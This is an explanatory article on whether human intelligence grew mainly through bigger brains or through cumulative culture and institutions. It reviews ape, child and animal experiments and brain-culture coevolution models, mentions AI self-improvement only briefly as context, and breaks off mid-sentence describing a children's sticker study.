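# Does intelligence grow through better brains or through accumulated culture and institutions?

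## What does it mean for intelligence to grow?

Human intelligence, in the broad sense of what people can achieve by learning and thinking, has grown over both evolutionary and historical time. Some researchers give most of the credit to better brains, and others to culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and institutions that people inherit, improve a little and pass on. In the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) traces the case for culture to 1714, when the philosopher Bernard Mandeville credited innovation to time and joint effort more than to individual genius.

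The disagreement also affects forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), arguing that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. How fast this process could run depends partly on whether a better mind is most of what progress needs or only one of several things it needs.

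### Three growths

Writers on the subject often run together three histories of very different length.

The longest period of growth is the divergence of humans from other apes, over some six million years. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) report in *Innovation in the collective brain* that the human brain is 3.5 times the size of a chimpanzee's, having tripled in the last few million years. Ways of life also changed, with stone tools, cooking and language, so we cannot separate the effect of brains from the effect of culture using the record of this period alone.

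Over the last ten thousand years, however, people went from foraging to farms, cities, writing, engines and computers without their brains getting bigger. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) report fossil estimates that the human skull stopped expanding roughly 200,000 years ago or earlier. Mental ability may still have changed since then, because size is a crude measure and fossils do not preserve the brain's wiring. But it would be a strange coincidence if brains had improved in step with technology, since so much of it arrived in the last few centuries.

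Average IQ test scores also rose with each generation across the twentieth century, a pattern psychologists call the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, some of the most striking gains came on tests of abstract pattern-finding that were supposed to be free of culture. A century holds only four or five generations, too few for natural selection to produce a large rise. The Flynn effect is a rise in the measured performance of individuals, whereas the growth of technology shows up mostly in what whole societies can make and do.

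Evidence about one of these histories does not automatically apply to the others. The stability of the human skull is a strong reason to look to culture for the origin of the steam engine, but it is no reason to think culture explains the difference between human and chimpanzee infants.

### The terms

*Individual cognition* is what one mind can learn, remember and work out, given what it has been taught. Adding up a restaurant bill in one's head is an example. *Capability* is what a person, group or machine can get done with whatever knowledge and tools it has. A phone immediately makes the same diner more capable of splitting the bill nine ways in a foreign currency, but leaves the diner's individual cognition unchanged.

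*Social learning* is learning by watching, copying or being taught by others, as when a child learns to tie shoelaces from a parent. Many animals learn this way, but fewer have *cumulative culture*, which is knowledge and skills improved over generations until no one could have invented them alone. Derex gives the smartphone as an example. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, list four requirements: someone changes a behaviour, others pick up the change by social learning, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements build on each other. Meerkat pups don't meet the last requirement. They learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no further improvements follow.

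In the *ratchet effect*, each generation keeps earlier improvements and starts from them. The name comes from the toothed device that lets a wheel turn only one way. For example, a daughter writes a correction in the margin of a family recipe, and her own children cook from the corrected version. How far the effect is special to humans is less settled than it was. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that animal cultures can accumulate changes too, and that human culture is distinctive because there is no evident end to what it can produce.

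Henrich and Muthukrishna call a population whose members share and recombine ideas a *collective brain*. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a group of BaYaka people in Congo who together knew 32 medicinal plants, though no single member knew all of them. In their 2016 paper, Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that an innovation doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron.

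An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises what people do, such as a school, a market, peer review or the post office. Harvard Magazine (2023) relates Henrich's example of the British postal reform of 1840, which let anyone send a letter for a penny. Henrich says innovation then spiked because many more letters were in circulation. The magazine gives no figures, but the example illustrates how a change in the rules can alter what the same people, with the same brains, manage to do.

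*IQ* is a score on a set of mental tests, scaled so that the average for a person's age group is 100. The *general factor*, or *g*, is a statistical measure of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. For instance, pupils with large vocabularies tend to be good at number puzzles too. Because *g* summarizes differences between people who take the same tests, we can't use it to directly compare a modern student with a Stone Age hunter. Many psychologists think a real common ability lies behind *g*, while Henrich and Muthukrishna suspect that the abilities cluster because modern societies train and reward them together.

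### Two answers

The view that better individual minds came first and made everything else possible leaves a puzzle about why early humans had such capable brains. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, could not see what use they had for a brain capable of mathematics and philosophy. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough, and he concluded that some superior intelligence had guided human development.

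The psychologist Steven Pinker answers Wallace without appealing to a guiding intelligence. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that reasoning about cause and effect was useful from the beginning. Animals and plants protect themselves with speed, armour or poison, which take many generations to evolve. A human hunter can think up a trap in an afternoon, then test and adjust it faster than the prey can evolve a defence. People could later apply this ability to abstract subjects because they readily extend ideas about space and force to things like time, ownership and causation. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution, beyond what people ordinarily call history, a primary role in explaining how the mind's mechanisms evolved.

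His position is nonetheless milder than "brains first", because he argues that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more valuable. Know-how is worth more to someone who can trade it, and language lets people learn a discovery without repeating the trial and error behind it.

Henrich and Muthukrishna take the opposite view, writing that human brilliance comes "from the sharing of information in communities and networks over generations". They mock what they call the myth of the heroic brain. Individuals look clever partly because they have learned tools for thinking from their culture. With Hindu-Arabic numerals and fractions, schoolchildren can solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the cleverest people of earlier societies. On this view, even the large brain evolved mainly for learning from others and passing on the results.

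The most direct confrontation between the two positions is *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's reply to Pinker and his allies. They grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. Their best-known case is the expedition of Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller who set out in 1845 to find the North West Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in northern Canada. When food ran short, the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the island, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and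 handle dogs, and spent two winters there safely.

Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, so the brain alone cannot explain why one group starved where the other lived. This is good evidence that a human brain was not enough to survive there, but it may still have been necessary, since nobody supposes that a chimpanzee raised by the Netsilik would have learned to sew a parka. The case is also a hard test of human reasoning, because a single stranded crew had about two years to work out how to survive. The ancestors of the Netsilik must have developed their techniques somehow, and the case does not show how much of that was insight and how much was luck and copying. Derex says it is still an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

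The cultural explanation also requires individuals who were clever to begin with. In the computer model that Muthukrishna and Henrich describe, cumulative culture is more likely to develop when the ancestors are already good at learning by themselves, because otherwise there is little worth copying.

### Share, necessity and present limit

Part of the quarrel comes from the question itself, because "how much is due to each?" can mean several things. Let capability be the product of two quantities:

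capability = brain × culture

Here "brain" means what a mind contributes at a fixed level of teaching, and "culture" means accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, including teaching. Any line between the two is awkward, because people learn mental skills such as long division at school. IQ scores reflect both, so a rise in scores does not by itself show a rise in "brain".

Suppose brain and culture both start at 1. Brain then rises to 2 and culture to 50, and capability rises from 1 to 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit for either quantity, but they illustrate the difficulty.

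One way to divide the credit is to count doublings. A hundredfold rise is about 6.6 doublings, of which brain supplied one and culture about 5.6. This is the same as taking logarithms, which turn a product into a sum:

log 100 = log 2 + log 50

Brain's share is log 2 divided by log 100, or about 15%, and culture's is the other 85%.

If we count in plain units of capability instead, the share of the gain that comes from brains depends on the order of events. The total gain is 99 units. Doubling brain while culture is still at 1 adds one unit, about 1% of the gain, but doubling it after culture has reached 50 adds 50 units, just over half. Logarithms give 15% in either order, which is a good reason to use them for bookkeeping but does not make 15% a measure of how much brains mattered.

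These calculations assume that culture would have reached 50 even without better brains, which may not have been possible. If a mind at level 1 copies too poorly, or understands too little, to hold any culture above level 1, then removing the better brain returns capability to 1. The brain's share of the growth in logarithms would still be 15%, even though all of the growth depended on it. Culture can be necessary in the same way. If brains grew larger only because there was so much to learn from others, then without culture they would not have improved either. Because two causes can each be necessary for the entire result, the percentages of growth that depend on each need not add up to 100.

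Much of the argument between the two camps comes from their explaining different things. Pinker mostly explains where the mental equipment that science required came from, while Henrich and Muthukrishna mostly explain why people with much the same equipment achieve such different things in different times and places. Someone could accept a large part of both accounts. They conflict mainly over the evolutionary period, when brain and culture were both changing and each may have been driving the other.

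The shares that brain and culture contributed to past growth are a poor guide to what limits growth now. In the example, one more doubling of brain would lift capability from 100 to 200, just as one more doubling of culture would, even though brain's share of the earlier growth was small. The limit depends on which of the two can still grow, and how easily. In humans, the brain has long been harder to enlarge. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that the leading explanation for the halt in skull growth is the increasing difficulty of giving birth to babies with big heads. That constraint does not apply to machines.

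Multiplication is also only an assumption. It implies that a better mind always helps in proportion, even if little else changes, but ordinary work often doesn't follow that rule. A chemist who has to wait a week for each test result will gain little from thinking twice as fast.

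## What can people do that other apes cannot?

A ten-year-old can read, multiply and name the planets, which no chimpanzee can do, but the child has had years of teaching and the chimpanzee has had none. To separate inborn ability from what culture adds, researchers usually give the same tasks to apes and to very young children, who have absorbed less culture.

### One set of tests for three species

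In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average, while the orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and averaged six. Each participant worked through 16 tasks with a human experimenter, which took three to five hours over several days.

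Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world. Participants had to keep track of a reward as it moved, judge which of two amounts was larger, or use a stick to get something that was out of reach. The other six concerned other minds. In the social learning task, an experimenter solved a simple but not obvious problem, and then the participant tried it. Other tasks tested communication, such as following a pointing finger to a hidden reward, and "theory of mind" (working out what someone else sees or intends).

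| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues compared two explanations of human ability. The first is that a bigger brain improves memory, learning and inference across the board, in which case children should beat apes by a similar margin on tasks involving objects and tasks involving people. The second, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to learn everything else. In that case, at some age before schooling,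 children should be no better than apes with objects but already well ahead with people. The results matched the second prediction.

### What the tie leaves open

Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes a report in *Science* that the researchers chose to test children at an age when they have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. We can therefore learn little from the tie on physical tasks alone. The important result is how far ahead the children were socially. Their lead is hard to reconcile with the idea that human minds are better at everything by the same margin. It fits more easily with the idea that humans learn faster in general, and that toddlers, who spend their days with people, show it first in dealing with people. On the physical tasks, the children matched animals that were on average four times their age.

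Later work suggests that the tie between children and apes doesn't last. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up in which Wobber and colleagues adapted the tests to compare how children, bonobos and chimpanzees develop. The children developed faster, and the patterns differed most in the social tasks. It is hard to say why children pull ahead, because they grow and are taught at the same time. Herrmann and colleagues cite one case that favours teaching as the explanation. Young children orient themselves in space much as apes do, while older children follow the habits of their own culture.

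The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Children clearly beat chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, including one that involved using a noise to work out where a reward was. On the fourth, which involved getting a reward with a stick, only 23% of children succeeded, compared with 74% of chimpanzees, and each participant had just one try. Without that task, the children's causality score would be about 80% and the chimpanzees' about 63%. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and accepted that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. In the social tests, about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees comes from the social learning task, which had only three trials.

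The children may also have had an advantage on tasks that involve reading faces and gestures, because a human tested everyone. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no significant difference when animals worked with their own kind. The children were also shyer than the apes around new people and objects, and their shyness had no relation to their social scores. This is good evidence that nervousness didn't hold the apes back, but weaker evidence that lack of practice didn't, since a toddler has spent two and a half years being shown things by people. The children had also been talking for about a year, so they may have learned some of their social skill.

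Researchers have since given versions of the tests to other animals. Pika and colleagues report that long-tailed macaques and olive baboons performed largely on a par with the great apes. In their own study, they adapted the tasks for beaks and tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months, though one bird dropped out during the second round. Even the four-month-olds had well-developed skills. The young ravens' results closely resembled those of adult apes on quantities, causality and all three social scales, although the ancestors of birds and mammals diverged about 300 million years ago.

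If macaques, ravens and chimpanzees all get similar scores, the tests may be too coarse to detect differences in general ability. Toddlers and chimpanzees could then tie despite a real difference, which weakens the case against general intelligence. The children's lead on social tests is harder to dismiss, because the tests did detect it.

### A box that rewards building on what others know

The social learning task measured whether a participant could copy a single solution. For the ratchet effect, each solution also has to become the starting point for a better one. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a three-stage puzzle box, described in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. Pushing a door sideways exposed a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide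 to the best one. The animals could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could win increasingly attractive stickers.

The researchers gave the box to 35 three- and four-year-olds in eight groups, and to groups of chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. Adding a trained chimpanzee to four other groups made little difference. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours, but 15 of the children reached it in two and a half hours.

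The researchers also counted 23 times when one child instructed another, with remarks like "push that button there", and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave another any food. Every child who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied others, while seven of the eight who never solved the first stage had none of this support. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together. They found no evidence that the apes failed because others stole their rewards or because dominant animals monopolised the box.

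They had not tested children alone, however. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, who included two of the original researchers, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time for up to 20 minutes (*Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, 2020). Nine reached the third stage without help, compared with 15 in the groups, a difference small enough to be chance. Company seems to have helped most at the start, since 19 of the lone children never solved even the first stage, compared with eight in the groups. Because some children reached the full solution alone, the original experiment doesn't show children producing something that none could have invented alone.

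This follow-up supports the brain-first side more than it might seem to, because about a quarter of the lone children solved in 20 minutes what one chimpanzee in 33 managed in 30 hours, and no other child had taught them anything about the box. Living among buttons and dials may still have given the children an advantage. Whiten, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, add that the box required small, fiddly movements that suit children's hands better than chimpanzees'.

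Whiten and colleagues therefore used a task with larger movements. They put juice outside the chimpanzees' enclosures and supplied sticks, straws and a folded tube. The tube worked best, but a chimpanzee first had to straighten it and unscrew a valve. In three groups with a trained expert, seven of the other 18 chimpanzees prepared and used the tube within ten hours. In three groups without an expert, none of the 25 chimpanzees did. Later, two chimpanzees in one of the untrained groups unscrewed valves, and a third discovered how to suck through an open tube. Two of the three learned the whole sequence by watching each other.

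These four or so chimpanzees formed a very small collective brain, but the process soon stopped. In another test by the same team, shelves offered better food for harder tasks. Groups of chimpanzees made 4.3 times as many inventions as chimpanzees working alone, but they didn't build on them. Groups of young children did build on their inventions, and all of them succeeded at the third of four levels.

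Failure in a laboratory is weak evidence that a species lacks an ability. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* (2018), chains of young children failed to improve a construction beyond what one child could build, although humans have more cumulative culture than any other species. Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues point out in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (2019) that groups with fixed members improve partly through practice, so a group's success doesn't show that a newcomer could start where the others left off.

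### Do apes copy, or only reinvent?

Some researchers think apes never copy know-how, meaning the actions that make up a technique. One ape may learn from another that nuts are good to eat, or where to find them, but then works out how to open them by itself. A technique can spread through a group in this way without any animal learning it from another. The proposal is called the zone of latent solutions, after the range of techniques a single ape could invent, and it holds that every technique apes use in the wild falls within that range. If so, ape culture could never produce a technique that no single ape could invent.

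Its supporters point to captive apes that have reinvented wild techniques without seeing them done, including chimpanzees that scooped algae and gorillas that processed nettles. Nut-cracking with stones is the hardest technique for them to explain. In one earlier study, captive chimpanzees did invent it. But when researchers supplied nuts and stones to a wild community that did not crack nuts, roughly 20 animals visited over more than a year and none learned how. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* (Neadle, Bandini and Tennie, 2020) reports that none of 13 zoo chimpanzees cracked a nut with a tool, either without help or after a person demonstrated the full action. Their average age was 31, and the researchers suspect that chimpanzees must learn the skill when young, so the result is inconclusive.

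In 2024, two teams published more direct tests. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each group was given a kind of vending machine containing peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. About 75 balls lay nearby at all times. For three months no chimpanzee worked the machine, though each group once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts.

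The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her over 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the skill, all after watching at least nine successful attempts. The order in which they learned also followed who had watched whom. Three months of failure before the training can't prove that no chimpanzee would ever have found the answer. The team also lost its recordings of hundreds of early attempts in a theft at the university, so part of the evidence rests on what the researchers remember seeing. Even so, it is hard to explain how 14 chimpanzees could have invented the skill independently when none had managed it in the previous three months.

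The same experiment shows that this learning is laborious for chimpanzees. One female, Renate, was nearby for 406 successful operations and never learned. People had also supplied the invention by training the first two animals, and there was no sign that the chimpanzees improved on it.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in an animal with a far smaller brain. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and uncover sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours but opened none. Training a demonstrator took about two days, and worked only when the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside demonstrators, and five learned to open the box without ever receiving that extra reward.

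The five bees that succeeded had all watched demonstrators squeeze past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five whose demonstrators made two separate pushes all failed. The successful bees may therefore have learned something closer to one long action than a two-step plan, but they still learned it from another bee after whole colonies had failed to discover it.

These experiments count against the strong claim that only humans can learn from others what they would not find alone. They also weaken that ability as an explanation of human success, since bumblebees have it and have built little on it. Human children do seem to copy far more reliably. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (2017), no child aged four to six built a particular tripod tower without a model, but children could copy the design without seeing anyone build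 it.

### Cultures that stop and cultures that continue

If other animals can pass on skills and sometimes improve them, accumulation may not be what sets human culture apart. Pigeons show that accumulation can require very little thought. When experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in a pair with a novice, the pairs found shorter routes home. In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, Dalmaijer (2024) reproduced the effect with simulated birds that headed roughly for home, stayed near their partner, remembered landmarks and avoided sharp turns. A novice has no memory of the old detour, so it drifts more towards home and pulls its partner with it. The next novice learns the slightly better route. Routes improved from one generation to the next without any other communication, but they could not improve beyond a straight line.

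This kind of limit is central to Morgan and Feldman's case that human culture is distinctively open-ended. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways parents affect their young without changing DNA: inherited changes in gene activity, and effects of the parents' own condition or behaviour. These two also accumulate changes, but eventually stop. After weighing seven possible differences, such as who inherits from whom and whether new variants arise at random, they concluded that human culture differs in the range of things it can come to include.

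In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan uses making his sons' breakfast to explain the mental side of the proposal. He has to fetch the pots, measure the ingredients, cook them and serve the meal, and each of these goals contains smaller steps that must come in the right order. Animals may be unable to imagine long sequences or goals within goals, so they run out of new things to add to their cultures. People can keep adding steps, or use one finished procedure as part of another.

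*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) describes the evidence that animal culture accumulates as limited, circumstantial and contested. Some of the disagreement is about what "cumulative culture" means. Reindl and colleagues point out that some researchers count any repeated improvement, while others require a result that no individual could have reached alone. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025), bighorn sheep that people moved to new ranges did not migrate at first, but over decades their descendants travelled further and became better at finding fresh grass. That is repeated improvement, but it may not meet the stricter definition, because the possible routes up a mountain are limited.

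Open-endedness describes the contrast well on either definition, but it doesn't yet explain it. Morgan and Feldman propose that the cause is the ability to handle goals within goals, which is still a hypothesis. The vending-machine chimpanzees could fetch a ball for use several steps later, so apes can manage some sequences, and the difference would have to lie in how long or how deeply nested those sequences can become. If the hypothesis is right, individual cognition explains a large part of why human culture developed so far.

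### Apes in human homes

The best evidence for the brain-first side comes from raising apes among people. This comes close to comparing different brains in the same culture, the reverse of the Franklin case. In the early 1930s the Kellogg family raised an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never spoke. In the 1940s and 1950s the Hayes family raised another chimpanzee, Viki, as their child, and after years of coaching she could produce about four words. Speech is a harsh test for apes because they have poor control over their voices. The bonobo Kanzi, who grew up at an American research centre, did much better with a keyboard of symbols and understood many spoken requests. But no ape has come close to learning the language and knowledge that an ordinary five-year-old picks up at home.

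The evidence comes from only a handful of home-raised apes, and a family can't raise an ape exactly as it raises its own baby. Still, the difference in outcome between ape and child is enormous, and the adults' behavior is very unlikely to explain all of it. Taking in human culture requires a human brain or something with similar abilities, so culture alone can't explain what people can do that other apes can't. Few defenders of the cultural view claim that it can, however, and these cases can't show whether the apes lacked general intelligence or a special talent for learning from people.

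Differences in brain anatomy leave the same question open. Pika and colleagues report that humans have about 86 billion neurons, the most of any primate, and that primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. This helps explain how a raven can match an ape on some tests despite its smaller brain, and it suggests that the number of neurons matters more than brain size. But the extra neurons in a human brain could serve general reasoning, social learning or both, and we can't tell from a neuron count which they serve or why our ancestors' brains grew.

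### What both accounts need

Both views depend on people being unusually good at learning from one another. This is obvious for the cultural view, but Pinker's account also relies on language to spread discoveries. Explaining a trap to someone is little use if they can't follow what you are trying to do. The large gap in social learning between toddlers and apes is the clearest evidence that people are better at this than other apes, even if the exact scores depend on a few trials.

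Both also need minds that can keep track of a long procedure and sometimes improve it. The chimpanzees in Zambia could learn to use the machine once someone had shown them, but in the three months before that, none had worked out how to use it. A willingness to teach and share is probably needed too, though children working alone also solved the puzzle box, which shows that it matters less for some problems than Dean and colleagues first thought.

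The two sides can still disagree about whether these abilities evolved separately or come from one general improvement in learning and reasoning, and about how developed they are at birth. Caldwell and colleagues raise the possibility that the human capacity for cumulative culture depends partly on experience, an idea they associate with the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. Toddlers may learn how to learn from others, just as they later learn to read. But Gua and Viki had much of the same experience and did not gain from it what a child does.

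## Did culture make human brains larger?

Human infants learn far more from growing up in a human home than the chimpanzees Gua and Viki did, so natural selection must have changed our ancestors' brains at some point. Large brains burn a lot of energy, make birth dangerous and take years to mature, so they spread only if they improve survival or reproduction enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Pinker, who describes a "cognitive niche", argues that better brains did this by helping people work out new ways to get food, whereas Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, who describe a "cultural niche", argue that they did it by helping people learn what others already knew. On the second account, culture was a cause of the large human brain as well as a product of it.

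### Two ways for a brain to pay

Pinker argues that extra intelligence was worth more to our ancestors than to most animals because of traits they had for other reasons. Walking upright freed hands that had evolved for gripping branches, so our ancestors could turn ideas into tools. Eating meat rewarded cleverness because catching animals takes more of it than gathering leaves. Living in groups let skills spread. Long childhoods fit this account because they serve as apprenticeships. Among the hunter-gatherers Pinker cites, men eat more than they produce until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. But hunters who need that long to become good are probably learning a great deal from older hunters, so the figures also fit the cultural account.

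Pinker's allies see copying as a way to save effort, because one person does the work of making a discovery and everyone else can easily pick it up. Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying, by itself, leaves a species no better off. In an invented example, knowing the right way to find food is worth 10 points and working it out alone takes effort worth 4, so a solo learner nets 6. The first few imitators copy solo learners and net almost 10, so imitation spreads. Imitators then increasingly copy other imitators, and because the environment keeps changing, more of what they copy is out of date. Imitation stops spreading when copies are right only 60% of the time, at which point everyone averages 6 points, as they did before anyone copied.

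Copying raises that average only if it helps the population produce new knowledge. Boyd and colleagues describe several ways it can. People can copy only when a problem is hard to solve alone. They can build up small improvements through the ratchet effect, since these are easier to find than a whole new technique. They can also copy the most successful of several people without knowing why that person succeeded. As useful knowledge builds up, brains that hold more of it gain an advantage. Boyd and colleagues suggest that this may explain the rapid growth of the human brain over the last 500,000 years.

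The argument is a good reply to the claim that copying must benefit a species because it takes little effort, but the argument still depends on some people being able to solve hard problems alone.

### A simulation of the cultural account

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues turned this reasoning into a computer simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran for 200,000 generations, or roughly the five to six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

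Each individual has one parent and inherits four traits, with occasional mutations: a brain size, a tendency to learn from others instead of alone, a tendency to learn from adults other than the parent, and an ability to pick out the most knowledgeable of them. It inherits no knowledge. A newborn learns either alone or from its parent, with these average results:

learning alone = ζ × own brain size

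learning from someone else = τ × that individual's knowledge

Here ζ (zeta) is how good individuals are at finding things out, and τ (tau) is how faithfully they copy. Results vary around the average, so a copier sometimes ends up knowing more than the individual it copied. No individual can know more than its brain can hold.

Suppose every brain has size 10, a solo learner gains 0.5 units of knowledge per unit of brain size (ζ = 0.5), and a copier acquires 90% of what the copied adult knows (τ = 0.9). A solo learner ends up with about 5 units of knowledge. Copying an average parent, who also has 5 units, yields only about 4.5, which is less than learning alone. Copying an adult who has 7 units yields about 6.3. Social learning is therefore better when some adults know considerably more than a solo learner would and the young can identify them.

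A second round of learning, which represents a longer youth, makes that search possible. Solo learners try again, while social learners may learn from adults other than their parent. Social learners who stay with their parent learn nothing more in this round. The researchers included this handicap so that social learning would not outcompete solo learning too easily.

Individuals may then move to another group. After that, they risk dying before they reproduce, and larger brains raise that risk. With a brain of size *b* and no knowledge, the risk is *b*²/10,000, which is 1% for size 10, 25% for size 50 and 100% for size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk by an amount that depends on the environment. It also lets a group support more members and, in most versions, gives an individual more offspring.

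These rules produce the runaway loop. Groups that know more grow larger, which gives their members more to learn. Eventually brain size limits how much each individual can know, so those with slightly larger brains can learn more, and the group's knowledge grows again. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a run as cumulative culture only if an average individual had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone.

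Most runs never got that far and ended with animals that learned mainly by themselves. Copying had to be nearly perfect if the run began with solo learners, or more than about 85% accurate if it began with social learners. Solo learning could not be too weak, or so good that copying was pointless. The environment had to reward knowledge well. The loop also failed when the best-informed individuals had too large a share of the offspring, because this favoured big-brained solo learners, whose populations often died out. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a separate model in which copying is also most useful at intermediate levels of knowledge, because animals that know too little give their neighbours nothing reliable to copy and animals that know a lot hardly need to copy.

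### How well the predictions fit

Muthukrishna and colleagues treated the outcome of each run as a species and compared these simulated species with real primates. The table gives correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Correlation between | Simulated species that learn mostly alone | Simulated species that learn mostly from others | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
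| Brain size and group size | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | −0.23 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of youth | −0.53 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | −0.21 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The simulated and primate figures in the first two rows match quite well, even though no rule in the simulation ties brain size directly to group size. However, the researchers already knew the primate figures, and the simulated ones depend on which settings they tried. Related species also tend to resemble each other, and allowing for this cuts the primate correlation between brain size and social learning from 0.69 to 0.36.

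The model's results for the length of youth match the primate data poorly. The simulated correlation of 0.17 comes entirely from species that learn almost everything from others, a class in which the researchers place humans and their extinct relatives. It vanishes among moderate social learners, where they place chimpanzees and capuchins, although real primates show a strong relationship. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that the simulation tracks the chance of a second round of learning, which they compare to adolescence, rather than the length of youth in years. This may explain the mismatch, but the model still doesn't predict long childhoods well.

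Diet offers another explanation for primate brain sizes. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, counts diet and ecology among the main drivers, though he thinks they can't explain human brain size by themselves. The simulation can accommodate this because one of its settings is how much knowledge improves survival in a given environment, but that setting can be made to fit almost any evidence. Muthukrishna and colleagues interpret high values as a rich environment, where brains should grow larger. But Key cites evidence that some of our relatives had larger brains in unproductive grasslands, perhaps because they hunted large animals there. A defender of the model could reply that hunting skill was especially valuable in a poor landscape, and it is hard to see what observation would rule that out.

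### A loop that runs on trickery

In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) simulated individuals who start with no memory for learned skills. Occasionally someone invents a skill, which may help the group hunt, help one individual take a larger share of the food, or be a useless ritual. Larger-brained children need more food from their parents.

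In the simplest version of the simulation, the only skills were tricks for grabbing food and useless rituals. Brains did not grow at first, because nobody could remember an invention and spare memory was a waste. Eventually an individual with a lucky mutation invented a trick small enough to remember. Others needed memory to learn it, and more memory preserved more tricks, so brains grew rapidly even though the tricks brought in no extra food for the group. At least in a simulation, then, culture can enlarge brains without making a population more productive.

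Brains stopped growing once individuals took so long to fill their memories that the benefits of more space no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Brains then shrank a little. Simple skills spread more easily than complicated ones because more individuals have room for them, so the culture gradually filled with efficient skills that needed less memory. Individuals became more skilled even as their brains got smaller.

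Skills in this simulation could not improve once invented, so it has no cultural ratchet. Markov and Markov also chose settings that would let brains evolve within 70,000 simulated years. Like the earlier simulation, theirs makes the loop plausible but is not evidence that it happened.

The trickery version also overlaps with the older Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, that brains grew because people competed to outwit each other. In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two ideas by testing 280 children aged three to seven in Vancouver. Each child watched one adult divide four stickers between two baskets and another adult choose a basket. The child then took the first adult's place for four rounds against the same opponent. A schemer would exploit the opponent's habits, while a cultural learner would copy the first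 adult.

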